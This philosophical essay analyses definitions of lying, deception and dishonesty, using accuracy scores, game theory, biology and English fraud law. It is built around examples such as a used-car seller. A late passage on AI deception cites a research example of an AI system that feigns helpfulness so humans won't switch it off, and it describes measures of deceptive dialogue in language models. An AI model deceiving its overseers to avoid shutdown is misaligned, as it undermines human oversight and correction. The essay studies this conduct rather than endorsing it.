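In *Lying, risk and accuracy*, Krauss (2017) argues that liars are to blame for putting their victims at risk, because people need accurate credences to get what they want. Krauss calls the increase in inaccuracy that a victim suffers by trusting the liar *epistemic damage*. The liar is to blame for the damage she *expects*, which she has to work out from her own credence. It would be irrational to hold one credence while thinking that another was likely to be more accurate, so she must regard any move away from her own credence as a move away from the truth.

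The Brier score measures how inaccurate a belief is. If the speaker's credence in a statement is *q*, she expects a listener with credence *c* to score *q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*c* − *q*)². The first term comes from the speaker's own uncertainty, and the second grows with the distance between her credence and the listener's.

Krauss uses such cases to argue against the usual definition of lying, which requires liars to believe that what they say is false. Suppose a speaker has credence 0.51 in a claim and asserts it to a listener whose credence is 0.5 and will rise to 0.8 if he trusts her. She expects his trust to raise his inaccuracy score from 0.25 to about 0.33. If she had been certain that the claim was false, she would have expected it to rise to 0.64. Krauss thinks she is to blame for the same reason in both cases, though less in the first.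 He compares the usual requirement to a rule that taking something worth less than $100 isn't stealing. He would replace it with a *worse-off requirement*, under which a lie is something the speaker expects to make the audience less accurate about what she said, if they trust her.

This has serious problems as a definition of lying. Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, imagines a speaker who is certain that something is false and says it to a person who is already certain that it is true. She seems to be lying, but she can't expect to make him any less accurate. Benton's other main example is a speaker who is 80% confident of something and says it to a listener who is also 80% confident of it. She is trying to tell him the truth, but she expects to make him slightly more confident, and so slightly less accurate by her own estimate. Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*,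 also rejects the worse-off requirement, and defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker thinks is more likely to be false than true. He suggests using Krauss's measure instead to judge how bad an attempt to deceive is.

Since the wide claim isn't a definition of lying, it can use this in much the same way. It also doesn't count Benton's truthful speaker as dishonest, because she doesn't speak in order to make the listener overconfident. But suppose a financial adviser is 80% sure that a fund will do well, and says "There's no question about it" so that her client will feel certain. On the standard definition, she hasn't deceived him about the fund, because she believes what he now believes. On the wide claim, she is dishonest if she chose those words to make him surer than she was, and that seems right. In a related example from the encyclopedia, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is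 safe and convinces Gertrude that it is.

### Less accurate than what

If the adviser's client began at 0.5, she would have expected him to score 0.25. Now that he is certain, she expects him to score 0.20, which is better. She has made him less accurate only compared with what he would have thought if she had told him how sure she was, which would have given him an expected score of 0.16.

The wide claim needs a baseline, and there are at least three candidates. Suppose Owen arrives with a credence of 0.5 that Ruth's gearbox is sound. If she says nothing about it, he will become a little wary and drop to 0.4. If she tells him everything, he will drop to 0.05 and leave. Instead she says, "It's an old car, it has its quirks," and he drops to 0.3. His belief is now more accurate than when he arrived, and more accurate than if she had said nothing, but far less accurate than if she had told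 him everything.

In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the economist Joel Sobel studies games in which a sender who knows the state of the world sends a message to a receiver who doesn't. He compares the message with the others that the sender could have sent. Some messages have the accepted meaning that the true state is in a certain set. Such a message is true if the state is in that set and a lie if it isn't. A true message is the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. This definition of lying doesn't depend on what the sender wants or how the receiver interprets the message, and Sobel accepts that it makes most ironic remarks lies.

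Deception, by contrast, depends on the receiver's beliefs. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with a less accurate version of the beliefs that some other available message would have produced, where all the probabilities have shrunk by the same proportion and the remainder has gone to false states. The full facts would have made Owen 95% sure that the gearbox was faulty, but Ruth's remark about quirks made him only 70% sure. Shrinking 0.95 and 0.05 by about a quarter and adding the remainder to "sound" gives 0.70 and 0.30, so her remark was deceptive, though it was not a lie. An inflated sales claim that every buyer sees through is a lie but isn't deceptive.

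Sobel rejects the receiver's earlier beliefs as a baseline for two reasons. A sender could count as deceiving someone who ignores her, if that person's beliefs became less accurate for some other reason. There could also be situations in which every message available to her was deceptive. On Sobel's definition, a sender cannot deceive a receiver who ignores her, and if there are finitely many messages, at least one is always not deceptive. Silence is no better as a baseline, since people draw conclusions from it too. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices American advertising, also accepts that an omission can be deceptive, but only if it matters to what a reasonable consumer does.

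Comparing a message with the best one available would not work as an account of dishonesty. It would count a woman as deceptive for saying that she is over forty when she could have given her date of birth. Sobel accepts that partial disclosure is deceptive when full disclosure is possible, which may be fine for a theory of games. But people are often vague because they are busy or bored, or think nobody cares.

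The wide claim avoids this if we take its wording about purpose seriously. We should then compare what Ruth did with whatever she rejected *because* it would have left Owen better informed, which in this case was telling him everything. If she had been brief only because he had a train to catch, the claim would not apply. This reading also covers Benton's liar who confirms an existing mistake, provided that she could have corrected it and chose not to. (If nothing could have changed the listener's mind, her lie is more like the student's denial to the dean.) The reading makes the wide claim clearer but no easier to accept, because the insurance buyer and the person who hides a birthday present still count as dishonest.

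### Accurate about which questions

A teacher tells a class of ten-year-olds that the planets go round the sun in circles, though the orbits are really ellipses. Suppose a pupil's credence that they are perfect circles goes from 0.1 to 0.9, which raises her Brier score on that question by 0.80. Suppose her credence in the right answer also goes from 0.5 to 0.9 on each of four other questions, such as whether the Earth goes round the sun and whether planets further out have longer years. Her score on each of those questions falls by 0.24, or 0.96 in total, so on balance she has become more accurate.

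The total accuracy of Owen's beliefs doesn't reliably distinguish Ruth from the teacher, because Ruth could lie about the gearbox and then improve his total by telling him the truth about the tyres, radio, mileage and previous owners. A better test is whether each would use a true version that was just as easy to follow. The teacher would, but Ruth has such a version and avoids it.

Limits on what a speaker can convey may also explain other innocent cases. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez treats a sender and a receiver as jointly managing a communication channel, and finds that perfectly cooperative signalling can count as deceptive under a well-known definition by the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

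Skyrms counts a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis give a shell game as a counterexample. A ball is under the second of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities go from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Skyrms's test counts this evidence as misleading because it raises the probability that the ball is under the first cup, where it isn't. But you have clearly learned something, and your Brier score has fallen from 0.67 to 0.50. Skyrms's test also has the odd result that one piece of evidence can mislead you and a second can mislead you again by restoring your original probabilities.

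Fallis and Lewis therefore say that a signal misleads when it makes the receiver's probabilities as a whole less accurate. (For deception, they also require that the sender benefit in a way that makes the error no accident. This requirement replaces the intention in the standard definition.) Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives numbers for such a case. Before any flash, a male gives a probability of 1/3 to a mate, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing. Once males have evolved to allow for the trick, a flash changes these to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If a predator sent the flash, the probability he gives to the truth has doubled. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the flash is sneaky but not misleading, which they admit is uncomfortable. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*,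 however, they offer a new account on which mimicry does mislead.

The conclusion depends on the question being exactly what is out there. A male looking for a mate presumably needs to know only whether there is one, and his probability that there is has risen from 1/3 to 2/3 when there is none. A commenter on the forum essay gave a similar example about people. Suppose that 98 people in every 100 tell the truth, half of them good and half of them evil, and that the other two are evil liars. You ask a stranger, who is in fact an evil liar, whether he is good, and he says yes. Your probability that he is an evil liar rises from 2% to about 4%, but your probability that he is evil at all falls from 51% to about 4%.

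Nobody in that position would be consoled to hear that his beliefs about evil liars had become more accurate. The wide claim can explain why, because it measures the listener's accuracy on the question the liar wanted him to get wrong, which was whether the liar was good. The teacher has no particular question in mind that he wants the listener to get wrong.

### When the listener knows how the speaker behaves

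So far the listeners have mostly taken what they heard at face value. But people know that sellers exaggerate, and they allow for it. Suppose that 70% of used cars are good and that a seller says "It runs well" about every car he sells. One buyer knows this, so she learns nothing from the remark and keeps her credence that the car is good at 0.7. Over many cars her average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the same as if the seller had kept quiet. Another buyer thinks that only people with good cars say such things, so he becomes certain every time that the car is good. He scores 0 on the good cars and 1 on the bad ones, which averages 0.30, so the seller's remarks have made him less accurate overall.

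The speaker's *policy* is the probability that he says each thing in each situation. She was safe because no listener who starts with the right probabilities and knows the policy can become less accurate on average by listening. The proof takes five steps.

1. Sort the cars into piles by what the seller says about them. In each pile, some fraction *f* of the cars is good.
2. Anyone who has the same credence *c* about every car in a pile averages *f*(1 − *f*) + (*c* − *f*)² on that pile. This is the formula from Krauss's case, with a real fraction in place of the speaker's credence. It is lowest when *c* equals *f*.
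3. A listener who knows the policy and the overall share of good cars can work out *f* for each pile. She adopts it as her credence, so she averages *f*(1 − *f*).
4. If she had ignored the seller, she would have kept her original credence, *p*, throughout. She would then have averaged *f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)², which is never lower.
5. Listening is at least as good in every pile, so it is at least as good overall. It makes no difference only if *f* equals *p* in every pile, as when the seller says the same thing about every car.

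The same argument works for the logarithmic score and for any other score on which the best credence for a pile is the fraction of good cars in it. In 1967, I. J. Good proved a similar result about decisions, showing that someone who maximises expected utility can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing.

On the logarithmic score, a listener who knows the policy and hasn't ruled out the truth from the start cannot lose accuracy on average, even if her starting probabilities are wrong. Her gain from a message is the logarithm of a ratio: the message's probability in her actual situation divided by the probability she gave it beforehand. The average of that logarithm is never negative.

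None of this protects the buyer on a particular occasion. Suppose the seller says "It runs well" about every good car and half of the bad ones. He then says it about 85% of his cars, and 70 in every 85 of those are good, so when a buyer who knows his policy hears it, her confidence that the car is good rises from 0.70 to 0.82. If the car is bad, she has become less accurate, and her score goes from 0.49 to 0.68. He has misled her, even though she knew he might. But she becomes a little more accurate about each good car and much more accurate about each bad car he doesn't say it about, so her average score falls from 0.21 to about 0.12. Sobel describes the same pattern, in which a rational receiver is not deceived "on average" but sometimes makes a worse decision because of what the sender said.

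Even the trusting buyer gets a better average score by listening. He is wrong only about the bad cars that the seller praises, which are 15% of the total, so he averages 0.15. On these figures, listening improves his score as long as the seller praises fewer than 70% of the bad cars. But this depends on using the Brier score, because on the logarithmic score a buyer who is certain and wrong even once has an infinite average.

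A speaker can greatly influence the decisions of a listener who makes no mistakes. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Only 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses a method of investigation in advance, and the judge knows what it is. The prosecutor's best choice incriminates all of the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for a conviction, so the judge convicts 60% of all defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty. Her beliefs still become more accurate on average, with her Brier score falling from 0.21 to 0.15.

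If the prosecutor chose not to use a more thorough method because it would have informed the judge better, the wide claim implies that he is dishonest. That is hard to believe, because he has told the judge exactly how he works, and it is a reason to add some further condition.

It is less clear whether that should be the communication condition. The proof gives it some support. If people's starting probabilities were about right, and a speaker keeps making them less accurate than they would have been without him, they must be mistaken about how he behaves. Usually they think he is more candid than he is. Telling people that you mean to inform them is an obvious way to give them that impression, so the condition picks out something that lasting deception often relies on.

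But the speaker need not have caused the mistake. The forum essay *Algorithms of Deception!* illustrates this with two short computer programs, which it then imagines as people. Reporter sees a long series of numbers from 1 to 4 and passes some of them on to Audience, who uses them to estimate how common each number is. He passes on every 4 but only a fifth of the others, and he never makes a number up. Only about 6% of the numbers are 4s, but Audience concludes that 25% are, which ruins her plans. Reporter happens to sell something that she buys in proportion to the number of 4s. If she had known his rule, she could have multiplied the other counts by five and got the right answer. But she treats his reports as complete, though he never tells her they are.

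Owen could easily be in her position if, say, he trusts Ruth because the last three people who sold him cars were honest. Ruth would then be exploiting a mistake she did nothing to create. The proof also works for evidence that nobody communicates. A buyer who knows how often sellers thicken the oil can allow for that when she hears a quiet gearbox, just as she allows for "It runs well". A buyer who has never heard of the trick can't. Knowing what sellers do protects the first buyer, whether or not any of them has ever offered to inform her.

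The proof compares listening only with not listening. By that standard, the seller who praises every car doesn't harm the knowledgeable buyer, but he leaves her inaccuracy at 0.21 when the truth about each car would have reduced it to 0. The insurance company was in a similar position. It may have known that some applicants hide their plans, and set its prices accordingly, but still have known much less about this man than he could have told it.

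## Aiming at error, foreseeing it and being built to cause it

The insurance buyer kept quiet because he wanted the company to stay ignorant. The wide claim applies only to people with some purpose like this, since the commenter who made it spoke of optimising decisions for inaccuracy. But nobody in the discussion said how much purpose that requires. You can want other people to be wrong, use their mistakes to get something else, tolerate their mistakes, or profit from them without ever thinking about them.

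### Four ways of causing an error

A tourist asks Ruth about a statue in the town square. It is of a mayor, but she tells him it is of a pirate, because she likes to think of him repeating this at home. Her goal is for him to be wrong, so if he believes her, she has deceived him on the standard definition. She is also dishonest under the wide claim, and the communication condition doesn't exempt her, because she asserted that the statue was of a pirate.

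Deceivers usually want the error only as a means to something else. When Ruth tells Owen that the gearbox has never given her any trouble, she wants his money, and she would be just as happy if he knew the truth and paid anyway. But she can't claim that his mistake was a by-product of trying to sell the car, because her plan depends on his making it. The wide claim has to cover means as well as goals, or it would apply to hardly anyone except people like practical jokers, who want the error for its own sake.

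In *Manipulation and Deception*, Cohen (2020) thinks that even intentionally causing a false belief is not always deception. He distinguishes convincing someone of a falsehood from merely manipulating him into believing it. Suppose Ruth keeps Owen talking until he is too tired to notice the rust. She has intentionally caused him to think the bodywork is sound, which is deception on the standard definition, but she hasn't convinced him of anything. Under the wide claim she is dishonest whether or not she has deceived him, since she is keeping evidence from him so that he will misjudge the car.

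An error can also be a foreseen side effect. Ruth parks in the shade because she burns easily, but this time she has noticed that the shade hides the rust. She would have parked there even if the car had no rust. On the standard definition she hasn't deceived Owen, and the wide claim doesn't apply to where she parked. But Owen walks round the car and misses the rust, and she could mention it. If she says nothing because he might offer less, she is keeping quiet *in order* to leave him mistaken, and the wide claim applies to her silence. When two people deal face to face, an error that one foresees rarely remains merely foreseen for long.

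The hardest case is an error that nobody wanted or foresaw, produced by a process that kept whatever worked. A company that sells vitamin tablets tries fifty versions of an advertisement and keeps the one that sells the most. That version contains the words "clinically tested". Somebody did test the tablets and found that they do nothing, but readers assume the tablets passed. The manager looks only at the sales figures and has never wondered why this version does so well. She hasn't deceived anyone on the standard definition, and the wide claim doesn't apply to her if it requires a person with a purpose. Yet the company has searched fifty advertisements and found the misleading one, as a swindler would have.

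Whether the company selected the advertisement for being misleading depends on why it won. The philosopher Elliott Sober describes a toy in which only small balls fall through holes to the bottom. If those balls all happen to be green, the toy collects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small. Similarly, the company selected the advertisement for being misleading only if it would have sold less to readers who understood it correctly. If it won because of an attractive photograph, the false impression it gives is a coincidence.

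### Errors that a speaker foresees

A definition of deception seems to need some restriction on the speaker's purpose, because speakers can foresee misleading people almost every time they speak. Alexander Pruss (2021) gives a quick argument for this in *Deceit and Double Effect*. Suppose you correctly tell someone that the car has new tyres, and she believes you. She surely already has some false belief, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Before you spoke, she did not believe "The car has new tyres and Sydney is the capital of Australia", because she didn't believe the part about the tyres. Now she does believe the combined statement, which is false, so you have given her a new false belief by telling her something true.

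One of Pruss's readers objected that this counts the same mistake twice, because the new belief is wrong only about Sydney, and she was already wrong about Sydney. The objection seems right, and it makes the argument look like a trick that depends on how one counts beliefs. Pruss accepted that the new belief might be harmless, but maintained that this was still a case of deceit. He also gave a more natural example. Children who first hear about particles imagine small, hard, round objects, as their teachers expect.

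The problem is most obvious with a large audience. Suppose a doctor writes a clear and accurate newspaper article about a vaccine, and 200,000 people read it. If one reader in a thousand misunderstands it, she has given 200 people a false belief. She knows this will happen, and that any other wording would confuse a different few hundred. If foreseeing an error were enough for deception, nobody could address a large audience without deceiving someone. The doctor could reply that her readers become more accurate on average, but someone who informs 199,000 readers in order to fool the other thousand could say the same.

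Pruss answers that deceit you foresee but don't intend counts for very little morally. He relies on the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with both a good and a bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent aims only at the good effect, the bad effect is not a means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the bad. The usual example is a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for pain, knowing that it may hasten the patient's death. The newspaper article also meets these conditions.

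But a distinction between foreseeing and intending also seems to excuse people who are plainly dishonest. Suppose Ruth has bet her brother that she can answer "yes" to every question all day. Owen asks whether the gearbox is sound, and she says yes. She wins the bet whether or not he believes her, so his false belief is a foreseen side effect, like his missing the rust, rather than her goal or her means. Under the doctrine, she may still have acted wrongly, because winning a bet is not a good enough reason to mislead a customer. But she was also dishonest, and the wide claim cannot explain that if it covers only goals and means.

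Lawyers say that a person *obliquely intends* a result if he accepts it as a certain consequence of what he does without aiming at it. A man who blows up a plane to claim the insurance on its cargo obliquely intends the deaths of the passengers. Krstić (2023) argues that many lies which seem to involve no intention to deceive involve an oblique one. Counting oblique intentions as intentions gives the right result about the bet, but it brings back the original problem, because Ruth also obliquely intended Owen to miss the rust, if she was sure the shade would hide it, and the doctor is practically certain that some of her readers will misunderstand her.

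Ruth's state of mind is the same in both cases. She foresees Owen's mistake, doesn't want it and goes ahead anyway. The difference is that by saying "yes" she invited him to rely on her about the gearbox, whereas she parked the car without inviting him to rely on anything. So it may be that foreseeing an error is enough for dishonesty if you have invited someone to rely on you about that very point, and that otherwise the error has to be your goal or your means. This clears the doctor, who invites readers to rely on what she wrote and not on their misreadings of it. (The teacher who says that the planets move in circles is more awkward, since he knows that this is false. But ten-year-olds presumably rely on him for something near enough, and the orbits are nearly circular.)

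Supporters of the communication condition are therefore partly right. Inviting reliance affects what counts as dishonest, but people can be dishonest without inviting it. In the discussion below Pruss's post, another reader suggested that you deceive people about something only if you assert it or imply it. Pruss replied with an example in which two people are hunting the same white stag, and one of them rubs out its tracks and lays false ones leading the other way. The hunter hasn't told anyone anything, but he made the false tracks to mislead his rival. Pruss also came very close to the wide claim in thinking that someone deceives the police if he uses a ruse to lower their confidence in his guilt from 99% to 30%, even though he doesn't expect them to think him innocent.

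### Speakers who don't care what is true

Some speakers don't even foresee an error, because they have no idea whether what they are saying is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described them in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986). A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether his words are true as long as they serve his purpose. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July speaker who goes on about how God guided the founders of the United States. He wants the crowd to think of him as a patriot, and isn't trying to give them any beliefs about American history, true or false.

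Suppose Ruth is selling a car for a cousin and knows nothing about it. Owen asks about the gearbox and she says "Smooth as silk", because that is the sort of thing sellers say. If the gearbox is faulty, Owen now has a false belief, but on the standard definition Ruth hasn't deceived him, since she doesn't believe the gearbox is faulty. Thomas Carson's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires only that the deceiver *not* believe what she gets the other person to believe. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a case in which Alyce puts a fake rabbit in a garden where a shy real one lives. Evelyn phones to say she is looking at a rabbit, and Alyce can't tell which one it is. If it is the fake one, Alyce seems to have deceived Evelyn, although she never believed Evelyn was wrong.

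Bullshit is a problem for the wide claim, because Ruth has nothing against accuracy. She would have been glad to hear that the gearbox was sound. But she wanted Owen to be much surer of it than she was, and by her own estimate that makes him less accurate. If she thinks the chances are even and her remark takes him from 0.5 to 0.9, his expected Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.41.

Frankfurt's own diagnosis helps more. He says that a bullshitter need not deceive us about the facts, but always misrepresents what he is up to. Ruth's remark persuades Owen only because he thinks she is telling him something she knows about the car. He is wrong about her, and she uses that error to make the sale, so the wide claim does apply to her. It probably doesn't apply to the Fourth of July speaker if everybody in the crowd knows what such speeches are like.

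English law treats Ruth's kind of indifference as fraud if it leads someone to act on a false statement and suffer a loss as a result. The leading case is Derry v Peek, which the House of Lords decided in 1889. An Act of Parliament allowed a tramway company in Plymouth to use horses, and steam if the Board of Trade agreed. The directors assumed it would, and published a prospectus saying that the company had the right to use steam. Sir Henry Peek bought shares because of the prospectus. The Board refused permission for most of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors for deceit.

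Lord Herschell said that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowing it is false, without believing it, or recklessly, not caring whether it is true. He regarded recklessness as a case of not believing, since someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it. He added that motive makes no difference, so it is no defence that the speaker meant no harm.

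The directors won, however. The Court of Appeal had ruled against them because they had no reasonable grounds for what they said, but the Lords held that a statement is not fraudulent if the speaker honestly believes it, even carelessly. Herschell added that anyone who shuts his eyes to the facts, or deliberately avoids looking into them, has no honest belief and is as much a fraud as someone who knows the truth.

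Recklessness is dishonest mainly when people are telling others something. If Ruth had parked in the shade without caring what the shade might hide, no one would call her a fraud. This fits the suggestion that someone who invites others to rely on her can be dishonest without aiming at their error. It also means that she doesn't always have to foresee their error, because it is enough that she knows she has no idea whether what she says is true.

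### Deception without an intention

Other definitions leave out the speaker's state of mind. The simplest, from the dictionary, is that to deceive is to cause someone to believe what is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this counts accidents as deception. For example, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers are willing to say that Steffi has deceived him inadvertently. But most people who write about animals want to separate deception from error.

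Biologists can't distinguish deception from mistakes by requiring an intention, because the *Photuris* fireflies that lure males with a false mating flash presumably have no intentions about what the males believe. On Brian Skyrms's account, which many biologists share in some form, a misleading signal is deceptive if the animals that send such signals systematically benefit at the receivers' expense. The *Photuris* female eats the males she lures. Steffi gains nothing from Paul's confusion, so she only made a mistake.

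The biggest problem with this account is that deceivers don't always gain and their victims don't always lose. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, point to white lies, meant to help the people who hear them. They also cite an experiment in which some participants told a lie that left them slightly worse off and helped someone else a lot. One of their animal examples is Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie. Afterwards Yeroen limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp made Nikkie leave him alone, it looks like deception whether or not Nikkie lost anything by it. Artiga and Paternotte admit that they found no real case of an animal that lost by deceiving others, so they invented some.

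They also object that some deceivers don't send signals, at least as biologists use the word. A cichlid fish in Lake Malawi lies still as if dead and attacks the small scavengers that come to eat it. For the pose to be a signal, the scavengers' response would have to have evolved as a response to the cichlid, and it did not. Krstić makes the same criticism and prefers Artiga and Paternotte's alternative account.

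Their account relies on functions, where a thing's *function* is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. They count something as deceptive if its function is to misinform others or keep them uninformed, and it succeeds. Natural selection gives the firefly's flash this function, and Ruth's intention gives it to her lie, so the account covers both. It also excludes mistakes. A capuchin monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks a predator is nearby misinforms the other monkeys, but monkeys have alarm calls because the calls are right often enough to be useful.

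The vitamin advertisement is deceptive on this account if the company kept it because the false impression sells tablets. But before any sales figures came in, the same words didn't have the function of misleading people, unless the copywriter had meant them to. Without that intention, readers who bought tablets in the first week were misled by accident, and only those who bought them later, say after a month, were deceived. Likewise, the first firefly to catch a male this way didn't deceive him. These results are odd, but they may not refute the account, since the early buyers were unlucky in a way that the later ones were not.

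People disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, so some definitions of deception for these systems require intention and others don't. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define an incentive to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions. Roughly, one agent has an incentive to deceive another about a fact if it gains by influencing what the other does, and the other would have acted differently if it had seen the fact for itself. In their main example, an AI system that doesn't share human aims behaves helpfully so that a human won't switch it off. Ward and others later required intention. In the version given in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition,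 and the first agent doesn't believe it. On this definition, an agent's behaviour determines what it believes, so a system that acts as though something were true can count as believing it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, require no intention. They measure how much further the listener's beliefs are from the facts after a conversation than before it, divided by the number of times the speaker spoke. A language model estimates what the listener believes. On a set of 60 conversations, this measure had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of deceptiveness, while the best of four other measures had 0.74. But it can't distinguish deception from an innocent mistake. And because it compares the listener's beliefs with his earlier ones, it wouldn't count Ruth's remark about the car's quirks as deceptive,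 since Owen was better informed after it than when he arrived.

### Whether dishonesty needs someone who knows better

Biologists sometimes call animals' signals dishonest. A fiddler crab that loses its large claw grows a weaker one that looks much the same, and still uses it to frighten rivals. But nobody blames the crab, and some people who deceive others on the functional account are not to blame either. Women in Renaissance Venice put belladonna in their eyes to widen their pupils, because people thought wide pupils were beautiful. Pupils also widen during sexual arousal, so wide pupils may have been attractive because they made a woman look interested in whoever was looking at her. If so, the fashion lasted because it misled people, which makes it deceptive on the functional account. The women knew nothing about this, so it would be absurd to call them dishonest.

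This suggests that dishonesty requires knowing better, while deception may not. To call someone dishonest is to criticise how she deals with the truth as she sees it, and a firefly or a crab has no view of the truth. But knowing better can't require knowing that what you say is false, or it would excuse Ruth when she says "Smooth as silk" about a car she has never driven. She doesn't know that the gearbox is faulty, but she knows that she has no idea whether what she says is true, which is enough to make her dishonest.

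On this view, the manager of the vitamin company isn't dishonest while she has no idea why the advertisement works. She becomes dishonest if a customer writes to explain what readers think "clinically tested" means and she keeps using the phrase. She is also dishonest if she has told her staff to keep such letters from her.

Self-deceived speakers are harder to judge. Suppose Ruth badly needs to sell the car and has persuaded herself that the gearbox only slipped because the weather was cold. She tells Owen that it is fine. On the standard definition she isn't deceiving him, because she believes what she says. The wide claim, which judges people by what they believe, doesn't apply to her either. This seems too lenient, since she believes it only because it suits her. She also responds to evidence differently from someone who is simply mistaken. If Owen mentions that a neighbour heard the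 gearbox slip last week, a mistaken seller would worry and take the car out to check, but Ruth would dismiss the report on the grounds that the neighbour is rather deaf.

One reply to the argument is that excusing unconscious bias rewards sellers for not noticing their own motives. Ruth gets the same price for the car as a liar would, with a clear conscience, and is probably more convincing because she is sincere. Biased beliefs also respond to incentives in a way that simple mistakes don't. If people expected to be blamed for believing what suited them, they would presumably do it less.

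This is a good reason to hold people responsible for convenient beliefs, but it doesn't show that they are dishonest. In response to Derry v Peek, Parliament passed the Directors Liability Act in 1890, which made directors compensate investors for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds for believing them. A director who had talked himself into something could no longer avoid paying by being sincere, and nobody had to call him a fraud. Calling bias "dishonest" also has drawbacks. Other people's motives are hard to see, and most of us find bias in our opponents much more easily than in our friends. If the word also covered bias, you could no longer tell whether someone called dishonest knew what he was doing.

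Even so, some self-deceived people know more than they admit to themselves, and their behaviour can show it. Suppose the gearbox slips only once the engine is hot, and Ruth sincerely says it is fine but always finds a reason to end test drives after ten minutes. Someone who believed the gearbox was sound would have no need to do that. She is avoiding the facts in the way Lord Herschell described, and "dishonest" seems the right word for her. If she would happily let Owen drive all afternoon, she is biased and perhaps should have been more careful, but she isn't dishonest.

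## Communicating an intention to inform

When Ruth says "yes" to win her bet, she is dishonest about a mistake she foresaw but did not intend, because she has invited Owen to rely on her. According to the communication condition, nobody is dishonest without something like that invitation. The commenter who proposed this condition supported it only with the joke about the dog's tail, but there is a serious argument for it, part of which goes back at least to Immanuel Kant.

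### The man who packs his luggage

A man packs his luggage so that people will think he is going on a journey, and they do. Kant's *Lectures on Ethics* treats this as deceiving people without lying to them, because the man has not undertaken to say what is on his mind and the others have no right to demand it. Kant adds that an untruth is a lie "only if I have expressly given the other to understand" that I am willing to share my thoughts.

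This is a claim about lying, so it is weaker than the communication condition. Kant admits that the man deceives people, and someone can be dishonest without telling a lie. In Kant's next, much less innocent example, John Law, the financier behind the Mississippi scheme, kept building so that nobody would guess he was about to abscond. He didn't lie by Kant's test if he never said he was staying. But investors who had taken the building work as a good sign are unlikely to have called him honest.

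The lectures are also uncertain evidence of what Kant thought. They come from students' notes of the 1770s, and according to *Kant in the Classroom*, the text that Menzer published in 1924 is one of thirteen manuscripts descended from a single set. Mahon (2003), in *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence*, warns that Kant was lecturing from another philosopher's textbooks and not necessarily giving his own views. Timmermann (2025), in *Kant's Duties of Truthfulness*, explains that Kant accepts in the early lectures that some deliberate falsehoods are innocent and not lies, but rejects this distinction in his later publications. Bacin (2022), in *Lying, Deception, and Dishonesty*, quotes one definition of a lie that Kant published in 1797, "intentional untruth in the expression of one's thoughts". So the older Kant probably wouldn't excuse a false statement because the speaker had never promised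 to be truthful. This doesn't affect the luggage example, because packing isn't a statement.

### Telling people things and getting them to think them

Whether the man with the luggage has communicated anything depends on what communicating is. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, tried to work out how telling someone something differs from merely getting them to think it. He starts from the idea that what a speaker means is what she intends to get across, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* puts it, and then adds requirements. If Ruth tells Owen that the gearbox is sound, she has three intentions:

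1. She intends Owen to believe that the gearbox is sound.
2. She intends him to recognise that she intends this.
3. She intends his recognising it to be part of his reason for believing that the gearbox is sound.

Telling someone something takes more than intending to produce a belief. A murderer who plants another man's handkerchief intends that, as do the man with the luggage and Ruth when she thickens the oil. But none of them wants anyone to recognise this intention, because the trick would then fail. If the neighbours realised that the man was packing to make them think he was leaving, they would stop thinking it. When Ruth lies to Owen, however, she is happy for him to see that she wants him to trust the gearbox, and conceals only that she doesn't trust it herself.

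People can also be open about what they want someone to believe without telling them anything. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and to recognise that he intends it, but the head would convince her whatever he intended. To illustrate what is missing, Grice imagines showing Mr X either a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X or a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident. The drawing might be a doodle, so it will persuade him only if he thinks the person who drew it means to inform him.

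Grice adds that recognising the intention must give the hearer a reason to respond, not just cause the response. He imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt and the intention behind it. The grunt doesn't mean anything, because the man can't decide whether to blush. A hearer, by contrast, can refuse to believe what someone tells him.

The communication condition probably shouldn't require all of this. Suppose Ruth hands Owen a genuine receipt for a new gearbox that a garage fitted to her other car. The receipt persuades him much as the photograph would persuade Mr X, so on Grice's account she may not have told him anything. But it would be absurd to call her honest because the receipt persuaded him. (Perhaps handing it over does tell him that the receipt is for this car, but the condition shouldn't depend on that.) To meet the condition, it is enough that she openly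 offered him the receipt as evidence.

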